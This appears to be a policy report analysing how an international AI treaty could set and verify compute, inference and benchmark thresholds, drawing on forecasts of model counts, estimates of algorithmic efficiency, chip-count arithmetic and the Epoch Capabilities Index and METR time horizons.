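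Scher and colleagues would require states to register and monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. A single cluster of that size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. But Rahman finds that a well-funded developer could exceed the proposed and existing compute thresholds by linking many sites that are each too small to need registration. He recommends countermeasures including chip tracking, financial investigations, whistleblower protection, and registration rules based partly on a cluster's memory. If he is right, a treaty that relies on the largest training run also needs a reliable count of chips.

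### Runs that cross borders

A training run can also span several countries. Rahman cites an analysis by Sevilla and Troynikov, who concluded that 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre could work on a single run. Suppose two countries each host half of a 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run. A strictly territorial rule might assign 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to each, so neither would reach a trigger of 10²⁵. The simplest remedy is never to divide a run. The treaty could assign the full amount to the developer's home state and perhaps also to any state that hosts a substantial share.

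The draft by Scher and colleagues partly addresses training runs that cross borders, because it treats chips that work together over a network as a single cluster. But each party registers only clusters in its own jurisdiction, so two governments would have to combine their records to measure the whole run. Moving a half-trained model raises a similar problem. A developer could train it to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in one country and continue to 1.2 × 10²⁵ in another, and only a record that follows the model would show the total.

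When a developer rents chips abroad, the evidence is also split between two states. The developer knows how many parameters and tokens it used, while the cloud company in the host state knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, so neither state can apply both formulas without the other's help. The host can still calculate a ceiling by assuming 100% utilisation. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days cannot exceed 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so with a trigger at 10²⁵, inspectors could ignore that rental unless it was combined with others. A customer that rents 10,000 for the same period could reach 7.7 × 10²⁵, and the host would have to notify the customer's home state.

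Such records would help settle disputes like the one over Moonshot's alleged use of chips in Thailand. They would work only if cloud companies knew who their customers really were and someone added up what each customer rented from different companies. The arrangement would also fail if the host state stayed outside the treaty, unless the developer's home state could demand the records from the developer.

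### A fixed line captures more models every year

Developers keep increasing the size of their training runs, so a fixed line applies to more and more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many there will be. They assume that the computation used for AI grows about fourfold a year, that 30% to 40% of it goes into training released models, and that developers divide this between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts for the total number of models above each line are:

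| Line (FLOP) | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| 10²⁶ | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| 10²⁷ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 |

The uncertainty is large, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2028. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, every actual count fell within the predicted interval, but some intervals were too wide for this to be a demanding test. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Its less likely scenarios ranged from 10 to 80. It projected more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts cover only models that become public, and Epoch AI does not count post-trained versions separately.

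Even if a few countries train most of the models, more states could cross the line, because each has to cross it only once and the same growth in computation brings smaller developers within reach. A line at 10²⁵ that singled out four states in 2025 could eventually include dozens, many far behind the leaders. The drafts therefore allow for changes. Miotti provides for a yearly review conference, and Scher and colleagues let the head of their technical body change a line immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. Both expect the lines may have to be lowered as training methods improve, which would bring in still more models.

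Alternatively, a treaty could tie the line to the largest run in the world. Kumar and Manning forecast that only 14 to 16 new models a year would come within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, with no upward trend through 2028. This would keep the inspectors' workload steady, but a state could leave the upper tier only because another state moved ahead. If the line were a tenth of the largest run, and that run grew from 2 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, the line would rise from 2 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. A state whose best model took 5 × 10²⁵ would then drop to the lower tier while still running that model. Setting the line would also require an accurate figure for the world's largest run, which its developer may well want to keep secret.

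## What happens to a compute line as algorithms become more efficient?

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability, which is a reason to lower a compute line. Tying the line to the world's largest training run would instead raise it over time.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. More developers can afford a given capability (the access effect), and every developer gets more capability for the same money (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because chips had become cheaper. Large developers usually reach a new capability first, and others reach it later.

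Effective compute expresses the algorithmic part of this in FLOP. It is the computation a developer actually used, multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a run of *C* FLOP after *t* years has an effective compute of *C* × *gᵗ*. A capability that took *C*₀ in the base year therefore takes

*C*ₜ = *C*₀ / *gᵗ*

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and more efficient algorithms divide that requirement by *g* each year. Three years later the capability would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if *g* is 3, 8 × 10²³ if *g* is 5, and 10²³ if *g* is 10. The highest of these figures is 37 times the lowest, so a treaty that adjusts its compute line needs a good estimate of *g*.

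### How researchers estimate *g*

The best-known historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 231 models released from 2012 to 2023. Its equation predicts a model's error on unseen text from its parameter count and amount of training data, and assumes that developers use both more efficiently every year. The computation needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That makes *g* about 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

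This estimate is now mainly of historical interest, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites it. It covers only pretraining and ends before developers began training models to reason at length. It also assumes that all developers were equally efficient at any given time.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability with a single score, which they fitted to the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

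capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

where *k* is how much capability extra computation buys and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, so that *b* stayed constant. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models from all developers, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so *g* = exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

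Because *k* is in the exponent, small changes in it change *g* a lot. The Llama 2 family alone gives a *g* of 4, with a 95% interval of 1 to 10, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, with an interval of 7 to 50. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Together the intervals run from 1, at which the line would never need to move, to 50, at which it would have to fall from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁴ in a single year.

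Predicting when more states will reach a capability requires knowing the rate of catch-up, which is how fast the computation needed for that capability falls once somebody has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates this rate for 2023 to 2025. Scher tracked how the smallest training run to have reached each of several capability levels shrank over time. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

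The results for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some rested on only two or three models. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, argued that such a spread makes the method unreliable. He also suspected that developers tune newer models to the benchmarks. Scher repeated the analysis without two models that Shah considered unusually inefficient, and got 16-fold and 44-fold. Scher and Shah still agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up progress.

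Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated progress that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies. Using 809 models, they found that shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 times a year. But the least training compute a major developer used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold in about two years, or almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Some companies used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. An average *g* could therefore badly underestimate a state that had one very efficient developer.

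The rate also depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the highest scores that developers could expect from a given amount of pretraining computation. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to older models still held for newer ones, but in mathematical reasoning the attainable scores kept rising. So a treaty might need to lower its line quickly or could leave it unchanged for years, depending on the harm it addresses.

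Anson Ho, who was also lead author on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. Ho's best guess for *g*, including post-training, was 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Much of the gain may come from better training data, so a ban on algorithm research might not stop the fall in compute needed for a given capability. Nearly all the data behind these estimates are from 2025 or earlier.

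### Gains that depend on the size of the run

All of these calculations use the same *g* for small and large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training small models. It replaced modern components of a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with older ones and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Together, the modern components accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

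They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the networks that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach an easy target, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale. Extrapolated to the larger training runs of 2023, the total gain since 2012 came to about 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
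|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
| All other changes examined | 2.6× |

The gains from the first two changes depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compare the logarithms of the gains, because the gains multiply, and on that basis these two changes account for 88% of the total. The total gain corresponds to a *g* of about 2.1. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, the total gain was only about 20-fold, which corresponds to a *g* of roughly 1.3.

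The study's main weakness is that it extrapolates from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs about 100,000 times as large. It also stops in 2023 and did not test better data experimentally. But a separate survey by a University of Chicago team, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also found that the largest advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate.

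An invented example shows how scale dependence would affect a treaty line. Suppose a new method is twice as efficient for capabilities that used to take 10²² FLOP, 8 times as efficient for those that took 10²⁴, and 32 times as efficient for those that took 10²⁶. A small state that can use 5 × 10²¹ FLOP gains as much as it would from doubling its chips. A large developer that can use 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP gains as much as it would from having 32 times as many chips.

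If the dangerous capability used to take 10²⁶, the line should fall to 3.1 × 10²⁴ as soon as the new method is known, and stay there until somebody finds a better one. But an analyst who watched the leading developers grow from the smallest scale to the largest would see the new method's advantage over the old one rise from 2-fold to 32-fold. This could look like steady algorithmic progress even though nobody had discovered anything new. In a real example from Gundlach and colleagues, one type of Transformer appears to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but does not improve at all when compared with ordinary Transformers.

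If most progress is like this, small states will catch up more slowly than a single *g* implies. Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* examined a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible. Efficiency at that size improved about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, or 2.2-fold with better use of data. At 1.6-fold a year, efficiency rises 4-fold in three years, compared with 27-fold at a *g* of 3. However, these models are far smaller than anything a treaty would regulate, and the 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found at a modest level of capability suggests that small states could catch up quickly if the dangerous capability turned out to be modest.

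Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that a cap on training runs would last longer than a *g* of 3 suggests, because capped developers could not benefit from methods that work best at large scale. A longer-lasting cap would weaken the case for the research restrictions in Scher and colleagues' draft. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that developers with limited compute might work harder to get more out of small runs. Past progress at small scale may have been slow partly because the best-funded researchers were working on something else.

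A treaty that only sorts states into tiers would not have this braking effect. Developers in the upper tier could keep enlarging their runs and finding methods that work at the larger scale, and smaller states could adopt any of those methods that also worked for them.

### A lower line is harder to check

An accurate line has to fall, but inspectors have more trouble with a low line than with a high one. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, the number of years until *n* H100s can reach it in 90 days is

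*t* = ln(10²⁶ / (3.1 × 10²¹ × *n*)) / ln *g*

| *g* | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 years | 5.0 years | 8.3 years |
| 3 | 1.1 years | 3.2 years | 5.3 years |
| 5 | 0.7 years | 2.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 10 | 0.5 years | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |

At a *g* of 3, a line that starts at 10²⁶ falls to what 1,000 H100s can do in 90 days after about 3.2 years, and a site of that size is hard to detect. At a *g* of 10, this takes 18 months. A state that trained for a year instead of 90 days would need a quarter as many chips, and newer chips would fit the same computation into a smaller building.

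In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes a point at which algorithms are so efficient that a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Limits on computation would probably no longer work then. Tracking every chip from the factory would delay the problem by making it harder to equip a hidden site.

If the treaty instead kept its line at 10²⁶, inspectors could still check it with some confidence. But after three years at a *g* of 3, a state could acquire the dangerous capability with a run 27 times smaller than the line.

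### Fixed, scheduled or revised

A treaty could keep its line fixed, make it fall on a schedule, or have experts revise it. The table compares these options for a line that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP. It assumes that 10²⁶ is the right starting point and that experts who revise the line every year estimate *g* perfectly.

| Rule | Error after three years if *g* is 3 | Error after three years if *g* is 10 |
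|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | 27 times too high | 1,000 times too high |
| Falls 3-fold a year | None | 37 times too high |
| Falls 10-fold a year | 37 times too low | None |
| Yearly revision | Up to 3 times too high | Up to 10 times too high |

A fixed line misses more cases every year, but lowering it too fast produces false alarms. Apart from easier verification, the main argument for keeping the line fixed is that a capability may become less dangerous as defences improve. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, that large developers could use their better models to find and repair software weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. But they warn that defence may be much harder in biotechnology.

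Lowering the line on a schedule lets governments plan ahead and needs no vote. The schedule's accuracy depends on a guess about *g* made when the treaty is signed, and the line would not adjust for sudden advances. If a new method made training 30 times as efficient overnight, a line falling 3-fold a year would take about three years to catch up.

Experts can revise the line after such an advance, and several proposals rely on them to do so. *Taking control* (2023) would have an international body set the line at 10²⁴ FLOP and update it as techniques change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends regular expert panels and fast procedures, like the European Commission's power to change the EU's threshold without a full parliamentary vote. The panels would use a broad set of capability tests and adjust the line when a model reached a given score with less computation than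 earlier models.

This method registers an advance only after somebody has used it to train a model and inspectors know how much computation the model took. Developers may keep both secret. The monitored band in Scher and colleagues' draft would help, because inspectors would see runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and could notice when small models became unexpectedly capable. Even then, if the panel met once a year and used six-month-old evidence, by the next meeting the line could be 5 times too high at a *g* of 3 and 32 times too high at a *g* of 10.

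Experts would also disagree about how far to lower the line. Ho's interval of 2 to 50 would let them defend any figure between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁴ after the first year. If the lower figure would move a state into the upper tier, its government could find a respectable estimate to support the higher one. A treaty could limit the damage by lowering the line on a schedule unless the panel agreed on a different figure, so that a deadlock would not leave the line unchanged.

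A treaty whose line falls over time also needs a rule for old training runs. Suppose a state trained a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the line was at 10²⁶. Three years later, with the line at 3.7 × 10²⁴, the run would exceed it, although the model would be no more capable. The treaty should compare each run with the line in force when the run took place, and count any later training under the newer line.

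Finally, the treaty needs to specify what happens once the line has fallen to the smallest run that inspectors can reliably detect. Lowering it further would still reclassify states that honestly declare runs above it, but a state with a hidden site could stay in the lower tier.

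## How do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning change what compute buys?

A compute threshold also becomes less accurate when developers make a finished model more capable without another large training run. Pretraining produces a base model, which predicts text well but has had little training in solving problems. Developers can add that training through reinforcement learning, which they need to do only once. Users can then get more from the same model by letting it reason at length before it answers, having it attempt a problem many times, or running many copies that work together. These methods, called inference-time scaling, require more compute each time the model is used. As a result, two models with the same pretraining loss can have very different test scores.

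### Where the gains come from and where they flatten

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, uses OpenAI's data on its reasoning models to compare reinforcement learning with longer reasoning. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The gain from reinforcement learning was roughly half as large, so matching the gain from 100 times more reasoning would take two such increases, or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

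Reinforcement learning also helps models benefit from longer reasoning. According to the essay *How well does RL scale*, reinforcement learning improved a base model somewhat even when its reasoning stayed the same length. The model improved much more because it also learned to make good use of about 30 times more reasoning.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning is often cheaper for tasks a model can already solve, but doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI's charts had few data points and no numbers on the computation axis, and in another study a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Reinforcement learning also lets models solve tasks that the earlier model could not have solved with any amount of reasoning. These gains are concentrated in tasks with checkable answers, as Ord points out in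 *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, so they are weak evidence about harms that depend on other skills.

If attempts are independent and something can recognise a correct answer, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt solves the problem at least once in *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, a hundred attempts raise the chance of success to 63%. If *p* is 0.01%, they raise it only to 1%, and if *p* is 50%, seven attempts are enough for 99%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same pattern for inference-time scaling in general: extra computation helps most when the model is competent but not yet reliable, while a weak model mostly repeats its failures.

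Teams of agents, which are copies of a model that use tools and work through many steps, waste some computation on coordination. In an analysis summarised in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), Ord found that a team of four needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each team member wrote half as many tokens as the single agent, so the team could finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents helped only as much as giving one agent 3 to 5 times as many tokens.

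Using compute inefficiently can be worthwhile if it produces a result sooner. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents solved a famous problem about fluid flow in 88 hours, writing about 130 billion tokens. Nearly 100 agents had earlier solved a related problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI executives said the larger effort cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents ran on an unreleased model that was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and it is unclear how far a weaker model would have got with more agents.

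### Computation at each use and inside training

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offered a rule of thumb for converting inference into pretraining:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and then uses 10,000 times the normal computation on each answer. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 60 times the threshold. The factor of 0.7 is uncertain. The studies Ord relied on put it between 0.5 and 1, which gives a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP in this example. Many techniques also stop helping after a few orders of magnitude of extra computation.

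The implications for a treaty depend on whether the extra inference happens during training or each time someone uses the model. Extra inference during use has to be repeated for every task. If each task takes 100 times more computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The training total doesn't include any of this computation.

During training, a developer can let a model reason at length and then train a new model to give the resulting answers directly. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero did this repeatedly. It searched through possible moves, calling its network thousands of times, and then trained the network to choose the moves the search had found. Its final Elo rating, which measures playing strength, was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, and even the lower rating is professional level. A treaty would count this kind of inference if its rules for post-training compute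 included the compute used to generate data. By October 2025, Ord had not seen a laboratory repeat the method successfully with language models.

In the original essay, from February 2025, Ord thought inference-time scaling could break training thresholds altogether. The revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), says only that it complicates them. Models from large training runs can also reason for longer, so the most capable models will probably still be ones that took a lot of compute to train. Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold, perhaps at 10²⁴ FLOP, for models post-trained to use long reasoning. This would cover the model in the example but make the rule more complicated.

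DeepSeek-R1 falls below the EU's training-compute threshold. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* puts its training at about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and notes that it matched the reported performance of o1. This is good evidence that a training threshold can miss a leading model, but weaker evidence that inference-time scaling is the cause, because both models reason at length and DeepSeek may have trained more efficiently.

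Extra inference also has diminishing returns. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a model in which halving inference compute and doubling training compute leaves performance unchanged, so each further gain requires multiplying one or the other. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes measuring capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of both. To apply this measure to a state, a treaty would need an estimate of how much inference the state can run, which depends on its chips.

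### How much can 10,000 chips run?

At 2 FLOP for each active parameter (one the model uses for that token), a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate a token. If a state has 10,000 H100s and they run at 10% of their peak speed, they produce

10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1 / (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.9 million tokens a second

or roughly 430 billion a day. How many tasks that covers depends on how long the model works on each one:

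| Tokens per task | Tasks per day |
|---|---|
| 1,000, a short answer | 430 million |
| 100,000, long reasoning | 4.3 million |
| 10 million, a hundred long attempts | 43,000 |
| 130 billion, OpenAI's fluid-flow effort | 3 |

The calculation leaves out the compute needed to read prompts and documents, and the extra compute needed to refer back to earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer. It assumes the whole model fits in the servers' memory. Chips spend much of their time waiting for parameters to arrive from memory, and the 10% is a rough allowance for this. Serving many users at once raises the percentage, and an 8-bit number format could double the peak speed.

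OpenAI's figures suggest that the example may be too optimistic by a factor of ten or more for a frontier model on this sort of work. OpenAI's agents averaged about 410,000 tokens a second in total, or 41 each. Under the example's assumptions, that would take only about 830 H100s, which would cost about $220,000 for 88 hours at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. OpenAI's executives mentioned a cost in the millions. The developer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens used in those 88 hours would cost $6.5 million, although public prices include a profit. If the example is too optimistic by that factor, 10,000 H100s would need several days for one such effort.

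### Why the chip stock gains importance

In a hypothetical example, State A has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has 10,000 H100s. State B's largest training run used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but it has 500,000 H100s. A trigger of 10²⁵ FLOP would put A in the upper tier and B in the lower one. If both models have the same number of active parameters, B can generate 50 times as many tokens. By Ord's rule, B's model needs about 13 times as much inference to make up for a training run six times smaller (6 to the power of 1/0.7 ≈ 13). B could use that much inference on every task, match A's model at its normal setting, and still complete almost four times as many tasks as A.

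A could also let its model reason for longer, and would stay ahead on any single problem where that helps, but it could do so for far fewer problems at once. So the largest training run becomes a poorer guide to what a state can do, while the chip stock becomes more informative, because it limits how many copies can run and for how long. This matters most for harms that need a lot of AI labour, such as attacks on thousands of computer networks.

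The amount of compute a state has matters much less when it needs only a few answers. Ord's revised report points out that someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon could use very long reasoning on a small number of tasks, so more models would be good enough. In the example, one server with eight H100s would generate 10 million tokens in about 42 minutes. Neither a chip count nor a training threshold would single out a state for using a server this way.

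A given stock of chips can also do more work over time. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a difficult set of mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Benchmarks may overstate the capability of small models trained on the answers of larger ones. Still, a trigger based on chips would have to fall as models needed less computation for the same work, much as a training-compute threshold has to.

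Ord notes that inference is also easier than training to spread across sites. A state can therefore rent inference compute in small amounts from several countries and keep it out of a count of the chips on its own territory.

### What can others see of inference?

*Beyond Training*, the most detailed survey of possible controls, rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use. It finds that regimes with training thresholds attach no duty to inference. The EU is a partial exception, because Ord notes that the code of practice for its AI Act requires developers to account for inference when they assess risk. But developers normally have no such duty for a model below the training threshold unless the EU's AI Office designates the model because of its capabilities.

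Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms use technology that large providers already run. Providers can record:

- how many tokens each request used, with reasoning counted separately
- which account sent the request
- which region served it, though not which physical chips

No provider in the survey reports the electricity used per request. Cloud companies already keep token records, mainly for billing, so treaty members could ask them to total the tokens by the customer's home country at little extra cost.

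These records are only as reliable as the company that keeps them. *Beyond Training* rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate against a state that runs the models itself and wants to deceive. The other three are partly effective: secure hardware that attests which model ran, cryptographic signatures on agents' actions, and limits on how fast each customer can send requests. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The pattern is still plausible because nearly all the mechanisms depend on an honest operator, and in a treaty the operator may be the government whose tier is in question.

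Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for one call to a model. But Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that an agent can make hundreds of calls during one task, and that these calls can together use more computation than training the model did. A limit on each call would not restrict a team of agents.

### Could companies disclose how they use their chips?

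*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much computation goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The purpose is to slow AI development, but a treaty could use similar reports to distinguish states that mainly train models from states that mainly run them. Auditors would have to check for hidden chips as well as visible ones, as they would for undeclared training runs. That requires a chip count, so the disclosures would supplement the national compute stock as an indicator but could not replace it.

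*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report what it uses its compute for. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, user, model and data, converts the chip-hours to a common unit, and sorts the jobs by purpose. It then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In the paper's invented example, 64% of the compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 19% goes to serving customers, 7% is idle, and the rest falls into smaller categories.

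It can be hard to tell from a chip's activity whether a model is being trained or used. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which looks like ordinary inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a reported ratio of about 1 part training to 4 parts inference. A meter that recorded only whether chips were generating text would count most of such a run as use. Dean and Larsen would therefore record whether the output later feeds into training, including output first produced for customers. But Lifland warns that a company could still do its research on someone else's chips, or through what looks like a customer account, and bring the results back.

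Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too easy to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all chip-hours, a state with 100,000 H100s could conceal the work of 6,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, nearly twice the EU's threshold. The disclosures could show that a state used most of its chips to serve customers, but could not rule out a large secret run.

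Dean and Larsen also rely on the law to punish false reports, first through California's rules for AI companies and later through financial disclosures. That would not work if a government had ordered the false report, so a treaty would need foreign auditors. Even an accurate disclosure covers only the past two weeks, and a state that uses its chips to serve customers today could soon use them for training.

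## Can benchmark scores decide a state's tier?

Testing a state's best model directly would avoid the need to estimate its ability from chips, training runs and reasoning time. A model's score on a benchmark is usually the share of tasks it gets right. A single benchmark could not serve as a trigger for long, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The best models then score so close to full marks that the test no longer separates them. An index that combines many benchmarks can remain useful for longer than any one of them.

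### From test scores to an index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is the slope, or how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. If *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21:

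| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

An inspector can also estimate a model's capability from its benchmark score *s*, since *C* = *D* + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / *α*. A model with 59% on WeirdML has an estimated capability of 145.4 + 0.364 / 0.08 ≈ 150, and 72% on ARC-AGI gives the same figure. In practice, different benchmarks give different estimates, so Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from every available result. It then sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only differences between models are meaningful.

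The last two rows of the table correspond to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which set the record in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). ARC-AGI can hardly distinguish them. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out a related weakness, which is that the ECI depends on how perfect scores are rounded down. The formula never reaches 100%, so Epoch AI treats a perfect score as 99.9%. On ARC-AGI alone, that would imply an ECI of about 178, whereas rounding down to 99% would imply 167. Other benchmarks reduce the effect, but this choice could still matter to a state near the trigger.

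The index's scores also have uncertainty intervals, which are narrowest for the states whose tier is least in doubt. In a table of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 an interval of 3 points, partly because it is so similar to GPT-5, which is used to fix the scale. The interval was 11 points for the French model Mistral Medium 3, 13 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and about 25 for Falcon-180B from the United Arab Emirates. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so Qwen3-Max's interval is equivalent to about 11 months of progress at the frontier.

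Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method and can now estimate how likely one model is to be better than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A treaty could use the same approach and reclassify a state only if its model were, say, 95% likely to exceed the trigger. But that would reward a state for allowing few tests, because fewer results widen the uncertainty interval around its model's score and make 95% harder to reach.

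A treaty would also have to specify which version of the index it uses. Epoch AI warns that a model's score may shift slightly when new models and benchmarks enter the data, even if that model has no new results. The change of method moved scores by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. That is less than a month of frontier progress, but states could still dispute it.

### How long a task can a model complete?

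The other prominent measure, the 50% time horizon, is easier to interpret. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results, relating the model's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This measures task difficulty, and the model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

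The horizon estimates become imprecise when a model can do most of the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* cites a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, which amounts to 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months. The estimate therefore couldn't show whether the model had passed a trigger set anywhere from 2 to 20 hours. The task set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to METR (2026). In May 2026 METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

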